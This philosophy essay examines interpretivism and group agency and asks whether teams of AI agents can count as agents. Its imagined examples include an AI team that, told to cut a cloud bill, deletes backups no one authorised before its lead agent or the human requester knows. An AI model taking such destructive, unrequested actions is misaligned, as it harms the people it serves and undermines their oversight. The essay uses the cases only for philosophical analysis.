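# Interpretivism about group agents and the intentional stance toward AI collectives

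## The intentional stance and the interpretivist view of agency

Interpretivism about group agents is the view that a group is an agent when the best way to predict and explain what it does is to ascribe beliefs and goals to the group itself. People often make such ascriptions, as when a newspaper reports that the Federal Reserve believes interest rates should stay low. The view comes from the philosophy of individual minds, where Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed its main versions in the 1970s and 1980s. Later writers, some of whom call it "interpretationism", applied it to companies, committees and other organisations. Engineers now build systems in which many AI agents work on one job, which raises the question of whether collectives with no humans in them can be agents too.

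### A robot in the kitchen

In philosophy, a belief is the attitude of taking something to be the case. Most beliefs are mundane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk, and a person can believe the mug is there without thinking about it. A goal, or desire, is a state of affairs that something is disposed to bring about. If the mug is not on the desk, the belief that it is there is mistaken, but the desire for it to be there is not, and someone with that desire moves the mug. An agent has both beliefs and goals, and acts to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

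A simple example of an agent is a kitchen robot that picks up whatever anyone drops on the floor and puts it in the bin. Seeing it do this once proves little, since the robot may just run a fixed route past the table every ten minutes with its scoop down. We can test this by dropping a fork by the door, putting a chair between the robot and the fork, and moving the bin. If the robot goes round the chair and gets the fork into the bin in its new place, it has achieved the same end by different means, which is good evidence of a goal. It matters just as much that the robot does nothing when the floor is clean.

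Other tests concern the robot's beliefs. If something falls behind the robot, out of range of its camera, the robot should carry on as before until it turns round. If someone lays a life-size photograph of a fork on the floor, the robot should try to pick up the photograph, because it would do so if it wanted forks in the bin and mistook the photograph for one.

Ascribed beliefs and goals predict behavior only in combination, so it is hard to test either alone. Suppose the robot carries the fork to where the bin used to stand and drops it there. It may only ever have been following a routine, or it may have the goal and a false belief about where the bin is. If it has the goal, it should do better once the new bin has been in plain view. If it still misses the bin after a week, an interpreter can keep ascribing the goal by adding increasingly odd beliefs, but by then the ascriptions no longer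 predict anything. It can also be unclear which goal the robot has. A robot that wants a clean floor and one that wants a full bin will both pick up a fork from the floor, but only the second has a reason to take one from the table.

### Three ways to predict what a thing will do

The tester is taking what Dennett (1981) calls the intentional stance toward the robot, a strategy of prediction that he compares with two others in *True Believers*.

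With the physical stance, one predicts a thing's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. A chemist does this in the laboratory, and so does a cook who knows what happens to a pot left on the burner too long. This method should always work in principle, but it is often hopeless in practice. The design stance takes less effort. One ignores the physical details, assumes that the thing has a certain design, and predicts that it will do what it was built to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight. But the design stance covers only designed behaviour, so one needs the physical stance to predict what the clock will do when filled with liquid helium.

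We take the intentional stance when even a system's design is inaccessible or too complicated to follow. As Dennett describes it, we first decide to treat the system as a rational agent. We then work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, we predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

The intentional stance depends mostly on what an agent "ought" to believe and desire, and Dennett gives some guidance on how to work this out. For beliefs, one ascribes all the truths that bear on the agent's interests and that its experience so far has made available. If someone watched a gun being loaded, we assume they know it is loaded, and we would need an unusual explanation to think otherwise. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will itself involve mostly true beliefs. For example, a man believes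 there is a snake on the barstool because he seems to see one and is in fact sitting a yard from the stool. For desires, one starts with those that need no further explanation (in people, survival, food, comfort and the like) and adds desires for whatever the agent believes to be a good means to those. One also starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and revises this downward as the evidence requires.

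Predictions of this kind are coarse. Nobody can use the method to predict which shares a trader will buy at 10.15 or what words a politician will choose, but it narrows the possibilities a great deal. A typical chess position allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, and the opponent will very probably play one of those. Because the method ignores how an agent carries out its plans, one can also chain its predictions together. Dennett points out that if the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, dozens of consequences would be easy to foresee: the president would confer with the Cabinet, the Cabinet would back the decision to suspend him, reporters would write it up, and readers would send letters. One of the actors in this forecast, the Cabinet, is a group, though Dennett doesn't discuss this.

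### Charity

Davidson reached a similar position by thinking about language. Suppose a linguist is trying to understand people whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past and one of them cries "Gavagai!" His cry depends on both what the word means and what he believes is there, and the linguist knows neither. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, she starts by assuming that the speaker reasons more or less logically and believes roughly what she would believe in his place. Together these assumptions make up the principle of charity, which is to interpret a speaker as mostly rational and mostly right.

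The name "charity" is a little misleading, because the principle has nothing to do with kindness. On Davidson's view, a creature that showed too little consistency would have no thoughts to interpret. Charity also allows an interpreter to ascribe error. If what she knows of the speaker's history makes a false belief more reasonable than a true one, she ascribes the false one. The demand for consistency applies to groups too, so an interpreter would have no basis for ascribing thoughts to a collection of people whose words and actions did not fit together at all.

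### From a method to a claim about minds

As described so far, the intentional stance is only a method, and anyone may apply it to anything. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. This was useful advice about protecting a water pump, and it did not commit the electrician to any view about whether lightning has a mind.

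Interpretivism goes further than using the intentional stance to predict behaviour, because it makes a claim about what it is to have a mind. For Dennett, to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour one can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance. To believe something in particular is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. A person can use the stance every day and reject this claim. Plenty of engineers say that a program "thinks" the printer is offline but would deny, if pressed, that it thinks anything.

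Dennett holds that observers are free to choose whether to take up the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is a matter of fact, so belief is not a matter of taste. On his view, its predictions come true because the behaviour has a pattern whether or not anyone is looking for it. A remaining worry is that predictive success is too easy a standard to meet. Dennett himself notes that one could predict a lectern's behaviour by ascribing to it a desire to stay where it is, so he has to explain why the lectern should not count as having beliefs.

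Interpretivism is easy to confuse with functionalism, the view that what makes a mental state the kind of state it is is its typical causes and effects. A functionalist would look inside the kitchen robot for a state that dropped forks cause and that, together with some other state, sends the robot towards them, whereas an interpretivist would be content with the pattern in what the robot does. A story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy brings out the appeal of the interpretivist's attitude. An alien called Rudolfo arrives on Earth, settles in the United States, and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic activist. We know almost nothing about what goes on inside his head, yet it seems natural to say he believes that tax returns are due on April 15.

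Interpretivism and functionalism overlap. An interpretivist can also describe beliefs by their causal roles, as long as the states that play those roles are posits of the interpretation and need not be found inside the agent. That is how Dennett can appear on lists of functionalists. Interpretivists disagree with functionalists who insist on real inner states, and this disagreement matters more for groups than for people. A board's inner workings are often open to view because people can read the minutes of its meetings, as they cannot read a brain. It is also harder to say where the inside of a group ends, since the members' talk with one another is behaviour as well.

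The other related view is instrumentalism, which treats ascriptions of belief as useful tools and denies that they are true in the full sense. The hard form holds that there are no beliefs, only a useful way of talking. The soft form holds that beliefs are real in the way the equator is real. The equator is not a physical line on the ground, but it can still be true that a country lies on it. Dennett's view is close to the soft form. The hard form is tempting for groups, and many people would say on reflection that the Federal Reserve's "belief" is a figure of speech.

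The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives two main reasons to think that groups literally have beliefs and intentions. First, courts hold tobacco companies responsible, and not just metaphorically, which seems to presuppose that the companies literally intended something. Second, ascribing beliefs and intentions to groups helps us predict what they do. Neither reason is decisive. A legal system can make a company pay for harm without finding that anyone intended it, and, as the entry concedes, false theories sometimes predict well. An interpretivist can reply to the second objection that if being reliably predictable is all there is to having a belief, an ascription that predicts reliably cannot be false. But this reply assumes interpretivism, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks there is more to belief than that.

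### Groups, aggregates and AI collectives

Not every collection is a candidate for agency. The philosopher John Searle describes people sitting in a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Saying that the crowd wants to get dry adds nothing to saying that each person does. The crowd is a mere aggregate. Its combined behaviour has effects, such as filling the shelter, but it has no beliefs or goals beyond those of the people in it.

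If the same people make the same movements as a scene in a play, they are acting together, and each has an intention of the form "we are doing this". Searle places that intention in the heads of the individual actors, so there need not be any further agent. A group agent is a group that has beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them. The best-known account of what this takes comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit, who helped extend interpretivism to groups. As *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) summarises it, the group must have states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both, but its members need not share those states.

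That last point distinguishes group agents from aggregates most clearly. Suppose a legislature, under pressure from constituents, votes to ban a medical procedure that none of its members thinks should be illegal. Most people would go by the vote in saying what the legislature believes, whereas on the simplest rival account, a group believes something just when all or most of its members do. Even if one refuses to call the legislature's position a belief, the vote, not the members' private opinions, indicates what the legislature is likely to do if someone challenges the ban.

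AI engineers use the word "agent" in a much less demanding sense than philosophers do. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber 2026) defines an AI agent as any component of a system that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without access to tools. This definition doesn't mention beliefs or goals, so a system with forty agents in the engineer's sense may contain forty, one, or none in the philosopher's sense. Many of the forty may also be instances of one model, meaning separate running copies that each have their own context, the text they work from.

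Collectives of such agents differ mainly in how the parts connect:

- An ensemble is several models or instances whose outputs a fixed rule combines, for example by majority vote. The members typically work in isolation.
- An orchestrated team has a lead agent or program that gives the others their tasks. In the version Weber describes, a manager agent breaks the job into subtasks and writes the workers' prompts, the workers may run in parallel, and a further agent may merge the results.
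- An agent swarm is many agents that coordinate with little or no central direction. They may divide the work among themselves by posting to a shared workspace, by voting or by holding auctions.

Real systems mix these arrangements. Central control was the most common in 2025 among the case studies Weber cites, which were published by one development platform. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, a 2026 survey of these architectures, notes that central control makes the lead agent a single point of failure. In a swarm, the agents share the coordination and can change it as they work.

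Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence that the connections between agents matter. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, they compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system across 260 configurations, holding tools, prompts and computing budgets constant. On a planning task, every multi-agent system did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70% depending on how it was arranged. Systems whose members worked in isolation amplified individual errors about 17 times, compared with about four times for systems with a central coordinator that checked the work. Someone who knew all about the members but nothing about how they were connected would therefore predict the system's performance poorly.

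This falls well short of showing that any of these systems is a group agent. The behaviour of a traffic jam also depends on how the cars are arranged, but nobody ascribes beliefs to it. Kim and colleagues define an agent system by its agents, their shared environment, the channels between them and the policy that coordinates them, which is a description from the design stance. So far, the further claim that the system wants something rests on an analogy with human organisations, the source of nearly all the examples in philosophical work on group agents.

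Whether the analogy holds depends on when the collective, and not only its members, is the right thing to interpret, a question that arises for boards and legislatures as much as for swarms. Suppose a company tells an orchestrated team of agents to cut its cloud-computing bill, and the team deletes backups that no instruction mentioned. An interpreter could attribute the goal behind the deletion to the worker that ran the command, to the lead agent that divided up the job, or to the team. The choice affects what she should expect next. If the goal belonged to that one worker, replacing the worker should stop the deletions, but if it belonged to the team, they should recur elsewhere in the team.

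## The argument that an interpretable group is an agent

The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen (2002), in *Organizations as true believers*, argued that some organisations literally have beliefs. Her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To have beliefs is to be reliably interpretable from the intentional stance.
2. Some groups are reliably interpretable from the intentional stance.
3. So some groups have beliefs.

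The same reasoning applies to goals, which would make such groups agents.

The first premise is interpretivism. Tollefsen defended it in her dissertation, *Interpreting Organizations*, which builds on Davidson and Dennett. The dissertation adds that an agent needs a rational point of view, the standpoint from which it deliberates and which it is responsible for keeping consistent. But her 2015 book, *Groups as Agents*, assumes interpretivism without arguing for it, as Ritchie points out in a review of the same title.

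Ritchie also asks who the interpreter is. Two people may interpret Ford differently, and one of them may be wrong, yet there seems to be one answer to whether Ford believes it should lower its prices. This suggests an idealised interpreter who doesn't make mistakes, but Tollefsen's evidence comes from ordinary people making sense of organisations.

### Ford and the Navy

Tollefsen supports the second premise with examples. Suppose petrol prices rise and we want to predict what Ford will do. We assume that Ford is rational, which for a car company means acting to maximise profit. It wants to avoid losing money on its large vehicles, and it believes that people are less likely to buy them when petrol is expensive. So we predict that Ford will discount them. We don't need to know who runs Ford or how its pricing meetings work. Dennett gave the same steps for predicting a person. In a passage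 that Ritchie quotes, Tollefsen describes interpreting groups as "just an extension" of interpreting individuals.

In her other example, Tollefsen explains a past event, a ship opening fire during a naval blockade. She consults the Navy's official rules of engagement, under which it will, in certain conditions, fire at anyone it believes to have hostile intent. The belief matters to the explanation because it could be false. If the target was a fishing boat with a jammed rudder, we need both the rules and the Navy's mistaken belief to explain the shots.

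Both examples are easy. A discount is about the first thing anyone would guess, and one correct guess proves as little about Ford as one retrieved fork did about the kitchen robot. Showing that a group is *reliably* interpretable would take a long run of successful predictions, and there are reasons to expect a mixed record. *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (2019) argues that an organisation's actions are the joint product of sub-agents with conflicting plans, so its goals can change quickly, and that outside stakeholders add to the instability. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cites Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow for the stronger claim that culture, rules, biases and competing interests shape the decisions of large organisations so heavily that these decisions will never approximate the choices of a single rational actor.

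Neither point refutes the second premise, because the premise is only about some groups and an interpreter can allow for lapses in rationality. But the premise is more plausible for Ford's prices than for a coalition government's position on issues that divide its parties.

### Is it only a metaphor?

Many people would agree that we can predict Ford this way and still deny that Ford believes anything. Anthony Quinton gave a well-known statement of that view in his 1975 essay "Social Objects". He called talk of group beliefs "plainly metaphorical", an indirect way of ascribing beliefs to the members. On his view, to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws is to say that all or most industrial workers are.

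According to Brouwer and his co-authors, more and more philosophers have since come to treat groups as having real attitudes, though not on a par with those of individual people.

Tollefsen (2002), in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, bases her case against the metaphor view partly on how social scientists explain things. They often attribute beliefs and aims to whole groups, and she argues that they have good reason to accept such explanations as adequate. She thinks that explaining the social world only through individuals' states of mind misses real patterns in it. In her Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on collective intentionality, she adds that if group beliefs were fictions, journalists, lawyers and social scientists would be spreading falsehoods all the time. This point is weak, since nobody accuses weather forecasters of spreading falsehoods when they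 say that the sun rises.

The entry has better arguments against the head count. Suppose every member of a philosophy department thinks that eating meat is immoral, but they all keep quiet for fear of their colleagues' reaction. We would hardly say that the department believes it. A defender of the head count can add that the members must also know about one another's belief, but the philosopher Margaret Gilbert has a counterexample. A company sets up one committee to write a dress code and another, with the same members, to assess the new phone system. The members all think spandex is unsuitable for the office, and they all know that the others think so. The dress code committee may well believe this too, while the phone committee has no view on it. An interpretivist can explain the difference by what we should expect each committee to do, since the first will probably ban spandex and the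 second will write a report about phones.

The same problem arises for AI teams, where it is easy to give two teams identical members. A company could staff a billing team and a security team entirely with instances of one model. If a team's opinions were determined by counting its members' opinions, any opinion common to the instances would belong to both teams, even one that makes no difference to what either team does.

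Interpretivism also offers an account of what two groups with the same belief have in common. Tollefsen imagines General Motors and the Federal Reserve both believing that interest rates should be cut. One might believe this because its directors formally decided it, and the other because its members all happen to think so. No single arrangement of members' attitudes would then be common to both groups. For an interpretivist, they share the belief because ascribing it helps us predict both.

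### List and Pettit's version

In *Group agency and social ontology*, Christian List summarises the position he developed with Philip Pettit. They hold that good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and goals to groups, but that the foundations of group agency are "individualistic". They think a group consists of nothing more than its members, organised in a certain way.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on interpretivism. We can't make sense of what certain organised collectives do unless we ascribe agency to them. If we need to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have provisional grounds for thinking it really has that property. So we have provisional grounds for thinking those collectives are agents. He compares these grounds with our reasons for believing in gravity and electromagnetic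 fields.

List's evidence for the first step is that economists model firms as rational actors, and many scholars of international relations model states the same way. He suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested agent better than any human being does. The argument doesn't cover mere aggregates or joint action such as a strike. In reply to those who stress conflict inside organisations, List says that members can disagree deeply as long as we still need to ascribe agency to the group to explain what it does overall.

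List and Pettit use a voting problem called the discursive dilemma to show how a group's view can differ from its members' views. Moen (2019) explains the problem in *Redundant Group Agency* before rejecting their conclusion. Suppose three business partners agree to buy a warehouse if, and only if, the price is fair and demand will last.

| | Is the price fair? | Will demand last? | Should we buy? |
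|---|---|---|---|
| Partner A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partner B | Yes | No | No |
| Partner C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each partner's are consistent. One solution is to vote only on the first two questions and derive the answer to the third from those results. The partnership then concludes that it should buy, although two of the three partners think it shouldn't. According to List and Pettit, a group that keeps its judgments consistent in this way has a mind of its own, in the sense that its attitudes don't simply mirror its members'.

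Moen counts List and Pettit as interpretivists, but List prefers a stronger view in his later work on AI. He thinks an agent must actually have states that represent the world and motivate action, and that being interpretable is merely good evidence of having them. If a highly predictable group turned out to have no such states, List would have to withdraw the claim that it was an agent, but an interpretivist wouldn't.

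List argues that sophisticated AI systems pass the same tests as well-organised groups, whichever of the two views is right. He describes group agents as a special case of AI whose hardware is social rather than electronic. The parallel is conceptual and doesn't rest on experiments with AI systems.

He also points out a difference between companies and AI systems. What a company thinks and does depends entirely on what its members think and do, whereas the designers and operators of an AI system only influence it causally. A team of AI agents resembles both, because its human designers are outside it but its member agents make it up, as employees make up a company. So we can ask about the team, as we can about a company, whether its attitudes reduce to those of its members. The voting problem, at least, applies to AI teams directly rather than by analogy, because it is a matter of arithmetic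 and can arise for three AI agents as easily as for three business partners.

### Predicting the driver

Some critics grant interpretivism but reject Tollefsen's second premise. They point out that when we follow another car, we can predict quite well that it will stop at a red light, pull away on green and slow down in heavy traffic. Nobody concludes that the car has beliefs, because we are predicting what the driver will do. The critics argue that whenever a distinct system is responsible for what a thing does, we are really interpreting that system. Executives are responsible for Ford's prices and senior officers for the Navy's gunfire, so according to this "target challenge", Tollefsen's examples show only that executives and officers have beliefs.

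The critics think the challenge also works against groups with no one in charge. Suppose a cooperative decides everything by consensus. We probably can't predict what it will do unless we know a lot about what its members want, and in that case we may only be predicting the members.

One reply is that executives are parts of Ford, while a driver isn't part of a car. A car is complete without a driver, but Ford without anyone to make decisions would be just factories and a trademark. The critics' principle also needs a stricter sense of "responsible" than causal influence. As List observes, parents strongly shape their children, yet an adult child is a separate agent. When we predict how a woman will vote, we are predicting her behavior, not her mother's.

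I think the best reply asks which beliefs and goals we would have to ascribe to the executives.

Ford's executives may personally want bonuses or long weekends, but we can't predict a discount from those desires. To predict it, we have to suppose that the executives are pursuing Ford's profits in light of what Ford knows about its customers, which is the interpretation of Ford that we started with. We would make the same prediction if Ford replaced its executives, whereas a car with a new driver may go somewhere else.

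The critics can answer that executives acquire these goals with the job. They say something similar about a naval officer who thinks the ship should hold its fire but shoots because the rules require it. On their account, the officer's commitment to following the rules explains the shot. That is a fair answer in the officer's case, but the warehouse purchase is harder to explain this way. We could predict the purchase from the partners' separate opinions and their commitment to the voting rule, but only one of the three judges that the purchase is a good idea, and that judgment will guide the partnership's next steps. The critics also doubt that interpreting a group adds predictive power once we have interpreted its members. Whether it does depends on how well each method predicts what the group does.

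A team of AI agents under one lead agent looks much more like the car. Suppose the lead agent receives the company's request to cut its cloud-computing bill, writes every worker's prompt and decides when the job is finished. If the workers only carry out its instructions, we can predict the team by interpreting the lead agent. List and Pettit's theory supports a similar conclusion. Moen explains that a group ruled by a dictator is not an agent in its own right, because its attitudes are just the dictator's. He says the same of groups that strictly follow the majority, so an ensemble that only takes a majority vote on each question would not be an agent in its own right either.

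But a driver uncontroversially has beliefs, while it is controversial whether a lead agent does. In older work on multi-agent software, Horn and colleagues argue from a case study that the members of such systems are true believers. Someone who denies that they are can't use the target challenge to attribute the team's beliefs to the lead agent instead, and should conclude that there are no beliefs anywhere in the team.

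Some teams with a lead agent are also less like a car than others. Suppose the lead agent sees only short summaries of the workers' findings. One worker notes in a shared file that nobody has opened the backups for a year, and another notes that they are the largest item on the bill. A third, which has a general instruction to remove unused data, reads both notes and deletes the backups before the lead agent has seen either. We couldn't have predicted this by interpreting the lead agent or the employee who made the original request, who would have been horrified. This example is imaginary and relies on the analogy with companies, but engineers could test a real team by replacing its lead agent and seeing whether the deletions continue.

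### Belief or acceptance

A second challenge concerns whether the attitudes we ascribe to groups are really beliefs. To accept a claim, in the philosopher's sense, is to take it as a premise for some practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent and build a case on it while privately thinking that he did it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four differences that K. Brad Wray finds between the two attitudes:

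- One can accept a claim without believing it, but not believe it without accepting it.
- Acceptance often depends on one's goals.
- Belief is a disposition to feel that something is true.
- Acceptance is voluntary, and belief is not.

Wray concludes that groups accept things but don't believe them, since they adopt their views voluntarily and with their goals in mind.

The difference between belief and acceptance is a problem for interpretivists because behaviour doesn't seem to reveal it. Ford will discount its large vehicles whether it believes that customers are avoiding them or merely accepts this for planning purposes. A critic can therefore keep the link between minds and interpretation but weaken the first premise to the claim that anything reliably interpretable either believes or accepts. It would then no longer follow that Ford has beliefs.

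Tollefsen replies to Wray that our inability to believe things at will may be a fact about human beings and not part of the concept of belief, so groups might be able to believe at will. Gilbert objects that Wray's side assumes, without argument, that group belief must have every feature of individual belief. Both replies weaken the case that groups only accept things, but they don't explain how an interpreter could tell belief from acceptance. An interpretivist could also claim that accepting something always involves believing it to some degree, but the lawyer seems a clear counterexample.

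A more promising way to tell belief from acceptance is to look at a wider range of behaviour, because a belief tends to affect whatever it is relevant to, while acceptance is tied to a purpose. The lawyer insists in court that her client is no thief, but she doesn't leave him alone with her handbag. Similarly, if Ford discounts its trucks on the grounds that demand is weak but keeps building new truck factories, that is some evidence that it accepts weak demand as a working assumption for pricing without believing it.

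The challenge is also weaker against the claim that groups are agents than against the claim that they have beliefs in the strict sense. An accepted claim can represent the world and guide action, which is the role List's definition of agency gives to belief. *Belief beyond groups* (2023) rejects group agency altogether, arguing that belief has to be integrated, in consciousness, into a framework of rational relations. This is an objection to interpretivism itself, so more evidence about behaviour wouldn't answer it.

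A lead agent can easily get an AI team to accept last year's sales figures by telling its workers to assume the figures are accurate, and the workers may then base a whole forecast on them. As with the lawyer, we can test whether the team also believes the figures by giving it another purpose for which they matter, such as deciding whether to repay a loan early. A team that only accepted them for the forecast should now start checking them. The lead agent's own attitude may not determine whether the team believes the figures. It could have recorded doubts in notes that the workers never see, and someone who read only those notes would wrongly expect the workers to be cautious.

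## A group's rational point of view

If an AI team's lead agent doubts last year's sales figures while its workers rely on them, the team has conflicting attitudes. A person can be in the same position. A man may plan both to catch the 8.15 train and to take his daughter to school at 8.20. Once he notices the conflict, he has to give up one of the plans, and if he just shrugged, we would wonder whether he had really planned to do either. In the team, however, the doubt and the confidence can coexist indefinitely, because no member has the job of comparing them.

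Tollefsen thinks that an agent must be able to resolve such clashes from what *Interpreting Organizations* calls a rational point of view. The agent deliberates from this point of view and is answerable for keeping the beliefs and goals within it consistent. She holds that organisations can have one.

### What counts as a point of view

In *Group Agency and Individualism*, the philosopher Carol Rovane (2014) distinguishes the point of view from which we deliberate from two others that are easily confused with it. One is an animal's bodily point of view, the place from which it perceives and moves. The kitchen robot, with its camera, has something similar. The other is a conscious creature's point of view on its own experiences, so that my headache is present to me and not to you. A company with offices in thirty cities doesn't perceive from any one place and presumably has no conscious experiences,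 but on Rovane's account it could still deliberate.

A rational point of view is also different from a set of shared opinions. Suppose all the tenants in a city think that the council should build more flats and cut taxes. They agree, but none of them has to work out how the council would pay for the flats. A group can also have a rational point of view while its members disagree. When Rovane's philosophy department at Columbia reviewed its doctoral programme, some staff wanted no requirements except a dissertation, and others wanted students to learn two foreign languages. They pooled all their considerations, and the department then had to weigh them together. Pooling a consideration commits the group to taking it into account, whatever the members privately think of it.

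According to Rovane, a rational point of view consists of the thoughts that an agent takes into account together when it asks what it would be best to do. To take proper account of them, the agent must resolve conflicts among them, identify its options, and work out what the thoughts jointly imply. Few agents do this well, and Rovane requires only that they be committed to doing it. A smoker who believes he ought to quit and criticises himself for lighting another cigarette has this commitment, even though he fails to live up to it.

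### Agents of different sizes

In her 1998 book *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane argues that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to overall rational unity, and that it extends as far as that commitment does. She rejects the usual assumption that each human being is one agent. People become committed to rational unity by taking on projects that they can't carry out on impulse. Someone saving for a house has to weigh what they want to buy now against the deposit they will need next year, and a career may require consistency over most of a lifetime.

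Some projects need unity across many people. General Groves, the officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, wanted to isolate its teams of scientists from one another for security. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, insisted that they meet to work out what their combined results meant. He also told them not to arrive with conclusions to defend. The scientists therefore reasoned from a large pool of findings and hypotheses, some of which individual members disputed or did not know about. Rovane regards this as one agent deliberating.

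Other projects take up only part of a life. Rovane imagines a student who lives in a very traditional immigrant home in New York and attends an elite public high school. If the student never tries to reconcile what she thinks at home with what she thinks at school, she may be two agents, even though the two share many beliefs, as any two people do.

Rovane says that in department meetings she reasons from considerations she would set aside if she were deciding alone. She says this reasoning literally belongs to the department and not to her, and that what remains is a point of view somewhat smaller than a whole human being's. In a later article, Rovane (2019) asks whether group agency is a social phenomenon, meaning a relation among separate agents who recognise one another as such. She answers that it usually isn't. The exchanges in a meeting are more like the thoughts of one person making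 up her mind. She makes an exception for a political community like the one Rousseau described, which exists only to serve its citizens' own ends. List and Pettit, by contrast, think human beings remain whole agents whatever groups they join.

One can accept Rovane's account of groups without accepting that their members have two separate points of view. A defence lawyer who accepts her client's innocence for the trial is still one person, and a professor can likewise accept her colleagues' concerns as premises for a meeting. Suppose a friend points out that the professor argued for a logic exam in the meeting but said over lunch that she opposed all exams. If she saw no need to explain the difference, that would be some evidence that she had two points of view. She is more likely to say that in the meeting she was working out what the department should do. This explanation reconciles her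 two positions, as we would expect of one agent with two roles.

For AI collectives, the account implies that we can't count agents by counting instances. Two instances that resolved their contradictions with each other might form one agent, while a single instance that handled two clients' work without ever comparing the two jobs might contain two agents. This extends Rovane's account by analogy, since her examples are all human.

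### Which organisations can we interpret?

The rational point of view helps Tollefsen explain why we can interpret some groups and not others. Interpreting charitably means assuming consistency, which is fairly safe with a person, who tends to resolve contradictions on noticing them. A group needs some arrangement to keep it consistent, such as meetings whose decisions bind later meetings, or officers who must answer for conflicting policies.

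Suppose the Navy ordered one ship to fire on anyone with hostile intent and ordered another, in the same conditions, never to fire first. If someone in the Navy would treat the conflict as a mistake, an interpreter can predict that one of the orders will soon change. If nobody would, she can still predict what each ship will do, but she gains little by ascribing a policy to the Navy.

By this standard, Searle's crowd in the park doesn't qualify. If half the people ran to the shelter and half ran home, nobody would have to decide which the crowd should do. Quinton's industrial working class doesn't qualify either, though a trade union might. A union can tell its members to accept a pay offer one week and to strike over it the next, but it will have to explain the change.

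### Three reviewers and a vote

Keeping a group consistent is hard, even if every member is consistent. Suppose a software company has three AI reviewers vote on whether to merge each proposed change into the main version of its program. They vote separately on whether the code is correct, whether it is safe, and whether it is both, in which case the company should merge it.

| | The code is correct | The code is safe | It is correct and safe, so merge it |
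|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

This is the same discursive dilemma that the three business partners faced over their warehouse. It arises because a different pair forms the majority on each question. A and B think the code is correct, A and C think it is safe, and B and C oppose merging it. Rovane's explanation is that people who vote the same way on one question often have different reasons, which lead them to vote differently on the next.

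The pattern need not be rare. If each reviewer independently says yes to each of the first two questions 80% of the time, and answers the third accordingly, the majority will contradict itself on about 10% of changes. Reviewers that are instances of one model will probably agree more often than independent ones, which should make the pattern less common. But changing the voting rule wouldn't reliably remove it. Pettit (2023) explains in *Five elements of group agency* that similar problems can arise with roughly any procedure that fixes the group's view on each issue from the members' views on that issue alone.

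Conflicting majority results aren't always a failing. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, imagines a television station asking three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace one of two programmes, *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Two viewers want the diving but disagree about which programme should go, and the third wants to keep both. A majority therefore favours dropping one of the programmes, but a majority also opposes dropping each. None of the viewers has made a mistake, and only the station has to resolve the conflict, because it has to fill the evening. If the viewers bought the station together, they would have to resolve it themselves.

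### The straw vote

Pettit's remedy is for the group to treat its votes as provisional:

1. Vote on each issue as it comes up.
2. Check whether the result is consistent with earlier results.
3. If it is, adopt it for the time being.
4. If it isn't, find the smallest set of results that conflict.
5. Reject at least one of them.

The reviewers vote that the code is correct and adopt that result. They then vote that it is safe, which is consistent with the first result, so they adopt that too. The vote against merging conflicts with the first two taken together, and the reviewers have to discuss which of the three results to give up. Any one of these repairs would do:

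| Result the team rejects | Correct? | Safe? | Merge? | Majority it overrules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | No | Yes | No | A and B |
| "Safe" | Yes | No | No | A and C |
| "Don't merge" | Yes | Yes | Yes | B and C |

Perhaps reviewer B shows that a stranger could use the new code to read customers' addresses, and the team withdraws its finding that the code is safe. The team then holds that the code is correct but unsafe, although two of its three reviewers originally voted that it was safe.

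Pettit says that a group that proceeds in this way has a voice of its own. A dictator's opinions exist before the group adopts them, and a majority's opinions follow automatically from the members' votes. He compares both kinds of voice to clothes bought off the rack. But the reviewers have to construct their position, because every available repair overrules some majority and the votes don't determine which one to choose. The team might also fail to choose any, and Pettit notes that if nobody will revise a vote, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve.

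The group could delegate part of this work. Pettit suggests that a committee might check for inconsistencies, or even dictate how to fix them, and in an AI team a fourth agent could do either. The reviewers would still construct the team's position if the fourth agent only reported conflicts, but if it also settled every conflict, the position would be partly its own.

A simpler solution is to vote on correctness and safety and derive the decision about merging from the results. But the team would then have to merge code that two of its reviewers don't want merged, however good their reasons. Townsend reports that Pettit objects to such rigid rules for the same reason. When our beliefs imply something we have good grounds to reject, it may be more rational to give up one of those beliefs.

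Rovane thinks it is a mistake to start from votes at all. Her department could have voted on whole, coherent sets of requirements. But the members might have favoured the winning set for different reasons, and then the only explanation the director of graduate studies could have given students is that it won the vote. If the department adopted reasons along with the requirements and let those reasons guide its later decisions, it would no longer be merely voting.

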